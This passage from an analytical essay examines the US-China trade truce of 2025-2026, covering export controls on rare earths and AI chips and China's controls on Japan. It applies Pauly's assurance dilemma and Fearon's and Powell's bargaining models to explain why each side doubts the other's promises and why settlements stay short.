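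China's legal powers had changed in the meantime. Medeiros and Polk attribute its early caution partly to unfinished rules and inexperienced officials. The government issued new regulations on dual-use exports in October 2024, and Geopolitechs traces the worldwide rare-earth rule to an article in them. The ministry had probably prepared much of the October 2025 rules before the affiliates rule appeared, because ten days was very little time to draft them from nothing. It still may not have used them without provocation, since governments often prepare retaliation they hope to avoid.

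White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* calls the October rules China's first use of its power to control exports between foreign countries, while Medeiros and Polk date the first use to the ban of December 2024. That ban applied to Chinese minerals that someone abroad passed on to the United States. The October rules went much further because they also covered products made in foreign factories.

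Kumar argues that American pressure alone cannot explain China's behaviour. China put duties of up to 218% on Australian wine after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. It also obstructed trade with Lithuania over a Taiwanese representative office, and Lithuanian exports to China fell by 91%. These cases show that China was willing to coerce countries that had not restricted its technology, but both times it mainly blocked imports, which is an older method than controlling exports.

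The new rules China issued during the truce support Kumar's argument more directly. In April 2026 the government gave itself power to punish foreign companies that help enforce other countries' extraterritorial rules or harm Chinese supply chains. Since July it has also restricted Chinese companies' investments abroad that would transfer controlled technology. Kumar sees technology denial as one of the aims, since such restrictions make it harder for other countries to build industries that compete with China's.

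American measures therefore explain the timing of most of China's retaliation in 2025, and China's greater leverage explains its scale. Better communication might have prevented the disputes over Huawei's chips and the affiliates rule, but probably not the rare-earth licensing requirements that China imposed in April in response to a tariff both sides understood.

### The controls on Japan

On 6 January 2026, ten weeks into its truce with the United States, China restricted exports of dual-use goods to Japan after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan might become involved if China used force against Taiwan. The notice barred exports to Japanese military users and for purposes that would strengthen Japan's armed forces, but the effect seems to have been wider. CSIS reports that in the first two months China's exports of controlled products to Japan fell by 43% and its rare-earth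 shipments by 78%. Two months is a short period, and some buyers may have stocked up beforehand.

These controls followed a political statement about Taiwan, not a foreign tariff or technology restriction as in 2025. Taiwan had also led to most listings of American arms makers, but that blacklist was largely symbolic. China was now using rare-earth supplies, which affect many civilian manufacturers.

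Xue Gong of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, doubts that China expected Takaichi to retract her remarks. China had earlier failed to make South Korea give up an American missile-defence system or Australia drop its call for an inquiry. Gong argues that the pressure on Japan was meant mainly to warn other countries, especially American allies deciding how strongly to support Taiwan. In Schelling's terms, the pressure would mainly be deterrence. The argument is plausible but hard to test, since a government that stays silent about Taiwan may never have intended to speak.

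China had already cut off Japan's supply of rare earths in 2010, after a collision near disputed islands, though Chinese officials denied an embargo. This time the ministry published a formal notice. Gong expects such legal measures to be hard to reverse, but China had suspended several against the United States within weeks of a deal. It also lifted its duties on Australian barley in 2023 and wine in 2024, after relations improved.

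The pressure on Japan also affects the United States. Japanese companies process Chinese rare earths and specialty metals for American defence contractors, carmakers and chip manufacturers. CSIS warns that a long disruption would probably reach those customers even if the truce between Washington and Beijing holds.

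## Assurance: whether compliance would end the pressure

A government that gives in to economic pressure gives something up immediately and then has to trust the other side to stop. Several disputes in 2025 began because one government thought its concessions had secured relief and then faced a new restriction. If negotiators expect this, they have little reason to concede, however much the pressure hurts.

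### The assurance dilemma

The political scientist Reid Pauly named this difficulty the "assurance dilemma" in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). He starts from Schelling's point that a threat works only if the target expects relief for complying. But many of the steps that make a threat believable also make it harder to call off. A president who wants to look determined may impose sanctions in advance, recruit allies or ask the legislature for tougher penalties. The target then has to wonder whether the president could still stop the punishment.

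The target's decision comes down to a comparison:

concede if: cost of conceding < (chance of punishment after refusing − chance of punishment after complying) × pain

Suppose, with invented numbers, that punishment would do the target 10 units of harm and conceding would do it 4. If the target expects a 90% chance of punishment after refusing and a 20% chance after complying, conceding reduces its expected harm from punishment by 7. That is more than the 4 units of harm from conceding, so it concedes. Now suppose the coercer hardens its threat until punishment after refusal is certain, but in doing so raises the chance of punishment after compliance to 70%. Conceding then reduces the expected harm by only 3, and the target refuses. Doubling the harm from punishment would raise that reduction to 6, and the target would concede again. But if punishment is equally likely either way, making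 it harsher will not produce a concession.

*When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's later book, gives three reasons why a coercer might punish a target that has complied, and a remedy for each. The table matches them with Pauly's account of the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme.

| Why the punishment might continue | Remedy | Before the 2015 Iran deal |
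|---|---|---|
| The same sanctions serve several demands | Tie each demand to its own sanctions | The US separated nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy |
| Allies or legislators can punish the target themselves | Win them over, compensate them or shut them out | A US law limited Congress's power over sanctions relief, and Israel decided against air strikes |
| The concession reveals past misconduct | Show the target how much is already known | Foreign governments and inspectors already knew a good deal about Iran's past weapons work |

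The timing supports Pauly's reading. Iran entered negotiations only after the danger of an Israeli attack had receded, which is hard to explain if stronger threats produce concessions. But Iran had also elected a new president, Hassan Rouhani, and the deal offered it large economic benefits, so assurance was probably one cause among several. Fear alone can also produce some concessions. In 2003, after the United States invaded Iraq, Iran scaled back its weapons programme without any assurance, though it moved some of the work underground.

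In 2018 the Trump administration left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and restored the sanctions. Manara Magazine (2026) overstates the damage when it argues that after such a reversal the value of any later promise "collapses". Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003 on American and British assurances, and in 2011 those two countries helped to overthrow its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, but Iran still signed its deal in 2015. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book, accepts that targets remember broken promises but finds that specific, well-designed assurances can overcome a bad record.

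### Power and a reputation for restraint

A powerful country can easily carry out its threats, but it can also make new demands after the target has complied. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) therefore argues that power makes threats more believable and assurances less so. A powerful country can offset this with a reputation for restraint, earned by keeping past bargains and not adding demands.

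A survey experiment in March 2018 tested the argument on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China calls the Diaoyu, and threatened to harass American forces nearby. Some respondents read that China was the stronger military power in the region, others that the United States was. Some also read that China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

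On a five-point scale, respondents rated a stronger China's threats about 0.4 points more believable and its assurances about 0.2 points less believable. Power helped China overall because its effect on the threats outweighed its effect on the assurances. The researchers suspect that extra power might hurt China when the threat is already fully believable, since it can then only make the target more afraid of what comes next. A record of restraint made the assurances about 0.35 points more believable without weakening the threats, and it made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

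The experiment concerned islands and warships, and its subjects were ordinary Americans rather than Chinese officials deciding about tariffs. It is therefore stronger evidence for the general mechanism than for the size of its effect in trade disputes. It shows that people give weight to a single past episode when they judge a promise, and both governments now have many such episodes to consider.

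### Why Beijing doubts American promises

Part of the American pressure would continue whatever China did, because it is meant to deny China technology. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in November 2026 that the best AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

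US negotiators kept such controls out of trade talks in September, according to The Korea Times. Pauly recommends separating demands in this way, so it could make a trade deal more credible. But neither government has published a list of the controls it considers national security matters, so Chinese officials can buy soybeans in return for lower tariffs and still not know whether a new technology restriction will follow.

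Disagreement between US agencies adds to the uncertainty. US investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting chips to China, which it denies. The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for failing to blacklist the company. Bessent said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the Trade Representative had supported the listing for months. He also said President Trump had made clear that China should get no Nvidia chip above the H100, although the administration had approved sales of the newer H200 eleven months earlier.

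Trump did not settle the argument, telling reporters that there were "two different views" and that he found both acceptable. He suggested that Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to".

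Congress can also impose restrictions that the president has not agreed to. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to rented computing power. Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) reports that senators from both parties objected when the administration loosened its chip policy in July 2025 while looking for leverage in trade talks. The Democrats won both chambers in the elections of November 2026, and many of them want stricter chip controls. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that lawmakers are close to agreeing on a ban on Chinese cars.

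Trump's assurances are largely personal. He told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem as long as both were in charge, but he has two years left in office. His administration has also issued new restrictions soon after talks that seemed to go well. It issued the warning about Huawei's chips just after the Geneva agreement, and the affiliates rule two weeks after the Madrid talks.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

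On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department released a rule on renting AI chips. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that earlier controls restricted chip shipments to Chinese-owned companies abroad, but not those companies' remote use of the chips.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. The same applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. VOA puts this at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Developers train leading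 AI models on tens of thousands of such chips, so the limit allows small projects without a licence but not the training of leading models.

The rule adds together the capacity of data centres that share work over a network, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting chips between buildings (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also covers chips that customers abroad have already installed. An operator that later starts serving Chinese customers above the limit needs a licence (National Law Review, 2026). Operators that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, or until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. Officials decide each case separately. They exempt computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, if the company files a notice.

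The United States requires a separate licence for chips bound for Brazil and four South-East Asian countries because US officials see a high risk of diversion there. The administration loosened its policy in one respect by formally cancelling a worldwide licensing scheme, issued by President Biden in January 2025, that the administration had never enforced.

The rule came out of the dispute inside the administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which a Commerce Department agency would not usually say about its own regulation. Four days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of spying for China. The Chinese government rejects the allegation. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the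 Biden White House, wrote on X that the scandal had driven the rule. The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content, since the House had passed a bill with the same aim ten months earlier.

Trump tried to limit the damage to the summit. According to US media reports cited by CNA, he put off tougher chip limits. "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there," he told reporters on the day the rule came out.

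### Beijing's protest and its restraint

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents. It threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", the state-run Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, but "denial" is a better description because the United States asked China for nothing in return for withdrawing it.

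It is harder to say whether the new US pressure broke a promise. The Straits Times interprets the ministry's wording as a reference to the trade truce. The two sides disagreed about whether an unpublished understanding ruled out new controls, as they had after the London talks of 2025. In Beijing's view, China had suspended its own mineral restrictions to calm the dispute, and Washington had added to the pressure anyway. American officials had also complained before the summit that China had not bought all the farm goods it had promised.

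On 24 November, the ministry extended the suspension of China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension was due to end on 27 November, so China could have retaliated without announcing anything new by letting it lapse. Shortly after the extension, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said China was being patient because different US agencies had "different practices", and that its response would depend on how much the rule hurt Chinese companies. The 90-day deadline and case-by-case licences mean nobody will know the extent of the harm for some time. Xi also has political reasons to avoid a crisis before a Communist Party congress in 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Chinese officials regard Trump as their best protection against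 the harder-line agencies. Retaliation days before or after his visit would have weakened his position against those agencies. Nvidia's decision to reinstate Huang, which Trump had lobbied for, may have encouraged Chinese officials, though China had probably planned the extension before then.

This restraint does not fit a simple version of the assurance argument, in which a target stops cooperating once the other side proves unreliable. China kept its side of the truce because the truce still gave it lower tariffs and because it could reverse course later. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai called this option a "re-escalation switch". China's ability to cut off minerals gives it a protection that smaller countries lack. It may even make American promises easier to believe, since breaking them would hurt the United States. Pauly similarly suggests that the dilemma may be milder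 if another great power can check the coercer.

### Can China's promises on minerals be believed?

American buyers have their own reasons for doubt. After the two presidents met in October 2025, Trump said the rare-earth issue was "settled", but China had paused only the controls it announced that month, according to Telegraph India's *Trump and Xi announce pause on rare earth controls*. The licensing rules of April 2025, which had caused the shortages, stayed in place.

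Supplies have remained low. In May 2026, Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026) put China's rare-earth exports at about half their level before the restrictions. In November, CSIS found that shipments to the United States were still about 75% below that level, according to HeadTopics' *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*, a Japanese version of a CNN report. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that supplies got worse over the summer. A fall in exports also does not prove that officials are withholding licences, because some buyers have found other suppliers or changed their products. But a 75% drop in shipments a year after the deal is hard to reconcile with a promise to let rare earths flow.

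Licensing makes a promise to end the pressure hard to check. If a shipment is late, the American buyer can't tell whether an official is applying pressure, protecting Chinese military secrets or working through a backlog. China offers no relief to buyers who supply the US armed forces, so for them the controls amount to a denial of supply.

China has fewer of the rivalries that make American promises unreliable. Its commerce ministry runs the licensing system, no opposition party can take over the legislature, and Xi is likely to stay in office beyond 2027. When the leadership decides to supply minerals, it can probably make its officials do so. But because power is so concentrated, no court or legislature can make the leadership keep its promises. An American company can challenge a Commerce Department decision in court, and Congress can demand the files, but a foreign magnet buyer has no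 comparable remedy in Beijing.

China's record of restraint is mixed as well. It lifted its duties on Australian goods once relations improved, but it restricted exports to Japan while its truce with the United States was supposed to keep minerals moving. American negotiators could conclude from this that China honours its agreements with the countries that have them, or that it will use the same minerals again in the next dispute.

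### Does assurance matter if the aim is denial?

Defenders of chip controls can object that assurance is irrelevant, because denial works whether or not Beijing expects relief. A vague or unkept promise of relief does no harm if nobody is trying to win a concession.

The objection is right about the controls themselves. Pauly agrees with part of it, advising governments that want brute force not to present it as coercion. But the United States also wants things from China, including rare earths, crop purchases and action on fentanyl. Issuing a new chip control during talks on these issues makes China doubt the rest of the bargain, whatever US officials intended. The administration needs Chinese officials to believe that the chip controls have some limit, even if it will never remove them.

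However, setting a limit would weaken denial. Chinese companies turned to rented data centres because direct purchases had become difficult, and they will look for another route if renting becomes difficult too. If a government promised to add no new controls, its existing ones would lose their effect. The remote-access rule therefore reflects a conflict between two American aims as well as poor coordination. Better coordination could have kept the new restriction out of the week of the summit, but the rule would still have been unwelcome in Beijing.

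### Proposals for more credible promises

Pauly's main advice is to narrow each measure and tie it to a single demand, so that the target can earn relief in stages. The larger and more complicated a set of sanctions becomes, the harder it is to convince anyone that officials will lift it. Officials have had little practice at lifting sanctions. From 2009 to 2019 the US Treasury's sanctions office listed twice as many people, organisations, ships and aircraft as it removed. Pauly proposes a separate office for relief, which would explain to companies what they may now do and check whether business has resumed. Providing relief would be fairly simple for tariffs, but a Chinese company that loses an American supplier because of the Entity List may wait years before trusting American parts again, so formal relief would be worth less to it.

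Legislation can make a promise to lift sanctions or controls more or less credible. In 2015 Congress passed a law giving itself a fixed period to block sanctions relief for Iran, and when it failed to do so the relief went ahead. Two years later it passed sanctions on Russia that restricted the president's power to lift them. The bills now before Congress to freeze chip controls would take chips out of the bargaining. China would at least know that those controls were not negotiable, and it might find American promises on tariffs and other matters more believable, provided the law also defined what remained negotiable.

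Pauly also recommends sanctions that expire on a set date unless the government renews them. A president could then let a penalty lapse without appearing to reward an adversary, and relief for the target would not depend on anyone making a politically damaging decision. Under the present truce, by contrast, the suspensions expire, and the restrictions return unless officials in both capitals act in time.

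## Why settlements have been short truces

The two governments agreed the Busan truce of October 2025 for one year and have since extended it by two months. A longer settlement would spare their companies from preparing for a new trade war at every deadline. Political scientists have studied the same puzzle in wars, asking why two sides fight when both would be better off agreeing to the same terms without fighting.

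### Three obstacles to a deal

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates the puzzle with two players who can share $100 if they agree how to split it. If they don't agree, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

| Player A's share of the $100 | Result |
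|---|---|
| Less than $30 | A would rather fight |
| $30 to $70 | Both prefer the deal |
| More than $70 | B would rather fight |

The middle row shows the bargaining range, which is the set of deals that both sides would accept. It runs from p − a to p + b, where p is A's chance of winning, and a and b are the two sides' costs of fighting as fractions of the prize. Here p is 0.5 and both costs are 0.2, so the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Higher costs of fighting would widen it.

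Fearon gives three reasons why governments may still fail to agree. One is that each side has private information and a reason to bluff. If both players feel sure of winning, each expects fighting to be worth $80, and no split of $100 satisfies them both. They could correct the mistake by comparing their strength honestly, but each gets a better deal by exaggerating, so neither believes the other. This fits April 2025, when each government expected the other to find the tariffs intolerable first.

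Another reason is a commitment problem. Both sides know which deals would suit them, but at least one would later have an incentive to break any such deal, and no higher authority could stop it from doing so.

The remaining reason is an indivisible stake, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon finds this less convincing, because governments can usually add money or concessions on other issues to a deal. For example, ByteDance and its American partners could not both be sole owners of TikTok's algorithm, but a licence let ByteDance own it and the partners run it.

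Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that indivisible stakes are also commitment problems. If two sides are equally likely to win a fight over a prize they cannot split, both would do better to toss a coin for it, because their odds would be the same and they would avoid the damage of fighting. The obstacle is that the loser might not accept the result.

Powell also finds that private information explains long conflicts poorly, because opponents learn each other's strength as they fight. The same is probably true of the United States and China. In 2025 each saw what the other could cut off and how quickly its own factories suffered, although neither knows the exact size of the other's stockpiles. Commitment problems are therefore the likelier reason why their deals since then have been short.

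### When power shifts too quickly

A commitment problem becomes severe when one side is gaining strength. Powell's model has two sides dividing a yearly flow of benefits. Either can start a fight that settles the division for good but destroys part of the benefits. Bargaining breaks down if:

growth in what the rising side could win by fighting > what the two sides together save by not fighting

In Powell's notation, the condition is δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]. Side 1 is the rising side, B is the value of all present and future benefits, M₁ and M₂ are what each side could secure by fighting, and δ is the weight both sides give to next year relative to this year.

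Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States and China divide $100 a year, and that a fight would destroy a fifth of it. The United States has a 60% chance of winning, so fighting is worth $48 a year to the United States (0.6 × $80) and $32 to China (0.4 × $80). Together they save $20 a year by not fighting.

Now suppose that China's chance of winning will rise from 40% to 70% next year. Fighting will then be worth $56 a year to China, so it will accept no less, leaving the United States at most $44. China could promise more today, but it would have no reason to keep its promise. The United States can expect $48 a year by fighting now, so it fights, although a deal that held could leave both sides better off. China could offer all of the first year's $100, but one year matters little in a long dispute. The yearly value of fighting to China grows by $24, more than the $20 that peace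 saves.

If China's chance rose only to 60%, fighting would be worth $48 to it. That would leave up to $52 for the United States, and the two could keep the peace. The terms would still change, because China would ask for more once it was stronger. Fearon notes that a declining power in this position fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, and need not fear an attack to do so.

A trade war does not settle anything for good, so Powell's condition is only a rough guide to this contest. The closest economic equivalent to the fight he describes is denying a rival technology in a way that slows it for many years. But the contest looks like his case in which power shifts slowly, where the two sides keep the peace by repeatedly renegotiating it.

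### The Busan bargain

At Busan the two governments mostly exchanged suspensions of measures they had introduced or threatened in 2025. The table combines their accounts.

| Subject | The United States | China | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Halved its fentanyl tariff to 10% and kept a further 24% tariff suspended | Suspended most of its retaliatory tariffs but kept one of 10% | One year for the suspensions |
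| Export controls | Suspended the affiliates rule | Suspended the rules it had announced on 9 October 2025 | One year |
| Shipping | Suspended measures against China's shipping industry | Suspended its countermeasures | One year |
| Purchases | None | Promised to buy soybeans, according to Washington | To the end of 2028 |

Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* reports that the United States also dropped the 100% tariff it had threatened for November. The United States kept its limits on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, its Entity List, the tariffs from Trump's first term and a 10% "reciprocal" tariff. China kept its rare-earth licensing rules of April 2025.

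The governments' published accounts differ on several points. The White House said China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed mineral controls. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) mentioned only a one-year suspension of the October measures, during which it would "study and refine specific plans".

The White House listed Chinese purchases of at least 12 million tonnes of soybeans in the last two months of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years. MOFCOM referred only to expanding farm trade, without giving a tonnage. The White House said China would remove its shipping countermeasures and end its investigations of American chip companies. MOFCOM said China would suspend the countermeasures for a year and handle "individual cases". It also credited Washington with "positive commitments" on investment, which the White House did not list.

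Vague texts made the deal easier to sign because each president could claim victory at home, but they also made it harder to enforce. An American official who complains about rare-earth licences is relying on a promise that does not appear in China's statement.

### How the Supreme Court changed American leverage

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court removed the legal basis of the tariffs that Washington had partly suspended at Busan. It ruled six to three that the emergency-powers law of 1977 does not authorise tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The law lets a president "regulate" imports, but the majority held that this does not necessarily include taxing them, a power the Constitution gives to Congress (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*).

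The ruling affected more than $130 billion that the government had collected from importers, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Within hours, the administration imposed replacement tariffs under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them. It has since turned to Section 301 for longer-lasting tariffs.

For China, the ruling ended the 10% fentanyl tariff and the 10% reciprocal tariff that remained after Busan. In October 2025, Trump had offered to remove the rest of the fentanyl tariff once China did more to stop the flow of the drug's ingredients, but the ruling removed it without that condition. The suspended 24% tariff also lost its legal basis, so the United States could no longer threaten to restore it.

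The president can also no longer raise tariffs as quickly. In April 2025 Trump raised the new tariffs on China from 54% to 145% in about a week. Section 301 tariffs take too long to be of much use as a threat in a standoff that lasts weeks, because they require an investigation, a period for public comment and a hearing. The US Trade Representative opened its inquiry into excess manufacturing capacity on 11 March 2026 and proposed tariffs on 25 November, more than eight months later.

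But the new tariffs should be harder to overturn in court. Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* judges that the required procedure gives them a "more durable legal footing". Justice Brett Kavanaugh predicted in his dissent that the ruling might not limit presidents much, because other laws also authorise tariffs. He has been largely right about China so far, since the proposed 20% rate equals the combined rate of the two emergency tariffs that remained after Busan.

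Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026) adds that the rate would be up to 10% for one list of Chinese goods and zero for goods the two governments have chosen through their Board of Trade. The notices do not explain exactly how existing duties count towards the total. Kelley Drye's description implies an increase of 7.5 percentage points for a typical Chinese good, while Steptoe's *USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination In Its Section 301 Structural Excess Capacity* (2026) puts the increase at up to 10 points.

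American officials can argue that a 20% tariff only restores what Xi accepted at Busan. Chinese officials can reply that the Busan agreement covered tariffs the court has since found unlawful, and that the threatened 40% rate would be twice as high. China's public response was mild, with a commerce ministry spokesman asking Washington to return to dialogue and saying that China "reserves the right to take necessary measures", VOA reports.

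China agreed to larger farm purchases three months after the United States lost its emergency tariffs, so the loss did not stop China from making new promises. It may have made keeping them less urgent, but the delay in carrying them out could be explained solely by American and Chinese officials' disagreement about who should act first.

### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026 without agreeing on a broader deal. The Beijing summit in May produced the Board of Trade, the Board of Investment and a Chinese pledge to buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year until 2028, in addition to soybeans. *China's US Soybean Buying Masks Broader Farm Trade Weakness* (Good, 2026) attributes that figure to a White House announcement.

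On 23 September, as Xi arrived in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of the truce, from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Bessent said he had discussed "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things" with Vice Premier He Lifeng, but did not promise one by January. China Briefing's *Xi-Trump Meeting in Washington* (2026) called the result "important but short-lived clarity" for businesses.

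The smaller agreements in September covered several subjects:

- Each government would cut tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods, mostly uncontroversial ones such as farm products and holiday decorations.
- China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028.
- A working group would discuss agriculture.
- The two sides would keep working to return rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels", which the White House did not define.

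CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

The extension took effect on 9 November. The National reports that China extended its suspension of its October 2025 mineral controls and of a 24% tariff on American goods. The United States renewed the suspension of its shipping measures and extended 178 exemptions from older tariffs. China thus kept its 24% tariff suspended nine months after the American equivalent lost its legal basis.

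When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their governments had not yet finalised the tariff cuts that Trump called a "30-for-30" deal. The Board of Trade had held its first meeting, by video, six days earlier. Trump asked Xi to "do some more for our farmers", while Chinese officials wanted the agreed tariff cuts before buying more. Guo Shan of Hutong Research asked how the two sides could discuss a broader deal if they could not deliver this one, CNA reports.

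This is a small commitment problem. Each side would gain from the exchange, but whichever moves first gives up leverage and has to trust the other to follow. They could cut tariffs and make purchases in matching stages, so that neither would lose much if the other stopped.

### The compliance record

China has largely kept its promise to buy soybeans but not its other purchase pledge. The United States has kept its suspensions in place but has also added new restrictions.

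| Promise | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| China buys 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025 | Reached in January 2026, after the deadline moved to February |
| China buys 25 million tonnes of soybeans in 2026 | On track in September, according to Bessent |
| China buys $17 billion of other farm goods a year | Purchases heading for a seven-year low |
| China lets rare earths flow | Shipments to the US about 75% below their earlier level, by CSIS's estimate |
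| The US suspends the affiliates rule and shipping measures | Kept and extended |
| The US halves the fentanyl tariff | Kept, until the court ended the rest |
| Both cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods | Not yet in force in mid-November |

The soybean figures depend on whether they count orders or exports, and over which period. Gu and Cang, in *China's soy purchases hit 12 million tons to meet US pledge*, relied on traders who said in January that China had booked the full amount. US export data, which take longer to appear, showed just over 8 million tonnes at that point. US soybean exports to China fell by 33% to 14.5 million tonnes in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to Good (2026), in *U.S. Warns China Over Farm Trade Pledges Despite Soybean Buying*. China can still reach its 2026 target because the target covers purchases in the calendar year, and by 29 October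 it had ordered 8.2 million tonnes from the new harvest.

Nearly all of these soybean purchases are political. Free Malaysia Today's *China hits 12 million tonnes US soybean target pledged in trade truce* (2026) reports that two state companies, Sinograin and COFCO, bought all of the first 12 million tonnes, much of it probably for state reserves. Private Chinese processors preferred cheaper beans from Brazil and Argentina, and American soybeans still face a 13% duty. The government can therefore stop the purchases as quickly as it started them, which makes them useful as leverage but a poor basis for lasting trade.

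By early November, US data showed no sales of wheat or corn to China for the current marketing year. China says further farm purchases depend on the September tariff cuts. The United States objects that China made the pledge in May, four months before the two sides agreed on the cuts.

Washington is also tracking Chinese purchases of Boeing aircraft and GE engines, a former senior US official told The National. A China Southern subsidiary ordered 50 Boeing jets in late November, which is progress, but airlines usually wait years for new aircraft, so announcing an order is easier than completing it. The official said some in the US government believe China has "overpromised and underdelivered".

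The American record looks better partly because its promises were easier to keep. The United States mainly had to leave its suspended rules alone, while China had to buy goods and approve licences every month. Washington also added measures the deal did not mention, including the forced-labour tariff of July, sanctions on two Chinese companies over Cuban oil shipping, and the November rule on remote access to AI chips. Chinese officials count these against the United States, although none revived a suspended rule.

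Washington has held back in at least one case. In December 2025 the Trade Representative found China's support for its chip industry unfair but kept the resulting tariff at zero until 23 June 2027, according to CBS News' *Trump administration says China's chip policies are unfair*. The delay lets American negotiators threaten a tariff that needs no further investigation.

### Mutual vulnerability or playing for time

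Some of this record suggests that the truce is self-enforcing, because each government can hurt the other badly and both know it. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but cannot trust each other. A single betrayal could be fatal, so the prospect of future cooperation does not help them. Betrayal in a trade dispute is less final, because a government that catches the other cheating can restore its own restrictions within weeks. This threat can keep both governments to the agreement without a court.

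The events of 2026 mostly fit this account. The United States kept the affiliates rule suspended even though it was disappointed with rare-earth shipments. China extended its pause on the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony eight days after the remote-access rule appeared. The American tariff proposal of 25 November exempted the goods on the Board of Trade's list. Each government complained about the other's conduct but did not end the truce.

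The alternative reading is that both governments are using the truce to end their dependence on each other. China is building its own chip industry, and the United States is paying for mines and refineries outside China. On this view, the truce lasts only while each still needs the other, and it weakens as that need declines.

If both governments wanted time to prepare, both should have preferred a long truce, so the negotiations over the extension are a partial test of that explanation. Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир'я до 2027 року* reports US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as saying that Washington first considered three to six months, while Beijing wanted a longer period of stability. China's preference fits the idea that it is buying time, but it would also fit a wish for lower tariffs.

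Washington's preference for a short extension fits this explanation less well, since new mines and refineries take years to build. Bessent gave a different reason. He told Fox News that he wanted to see whether China could be "a bit more fulsome in enacting the agreement", according to Yeni Şafak's *US and China extend bilateral trade truce through Jan. 10*. A short deadline gives the United States an early chance to punish poor compliance. Wu Xinbo, a Fudan University scholar who has advised China's foreign ministry, was relaxed about the short extension. He told Bloomberg that the United States could not free itself from Chinese rare earths in two months and would have to come back and ask for more.

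Powell's condition shows why falling dependence could still endanger the truce later. If both sides care enough about the future, bargaining breaks down once the odds shift by more than d / (1 − d), where d is the share of the benefits that a fight would destroy. This threshold is 25 percentage points when d is 20%, as in the example above, about 11 points when d is 10%, and about 5 points when d is 5%. If two countries became less dependent at the same pace, their relative strength would stay the same, but a smaller shift in the odds could then upset the peace between them.

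Dependence is falling slowly for now, as China's work on lithography and Japan's long search for other rare-earth suppliers suggest. Little can change within a two-month truce, which makes renewal fairly safe. A ten-year agreement would be much harder, because neither government knows which will be stronger in 2036 or whether the stronger one would keep to the terms. Mutual vulnerability therefore explains the truce's survival better than its short length.

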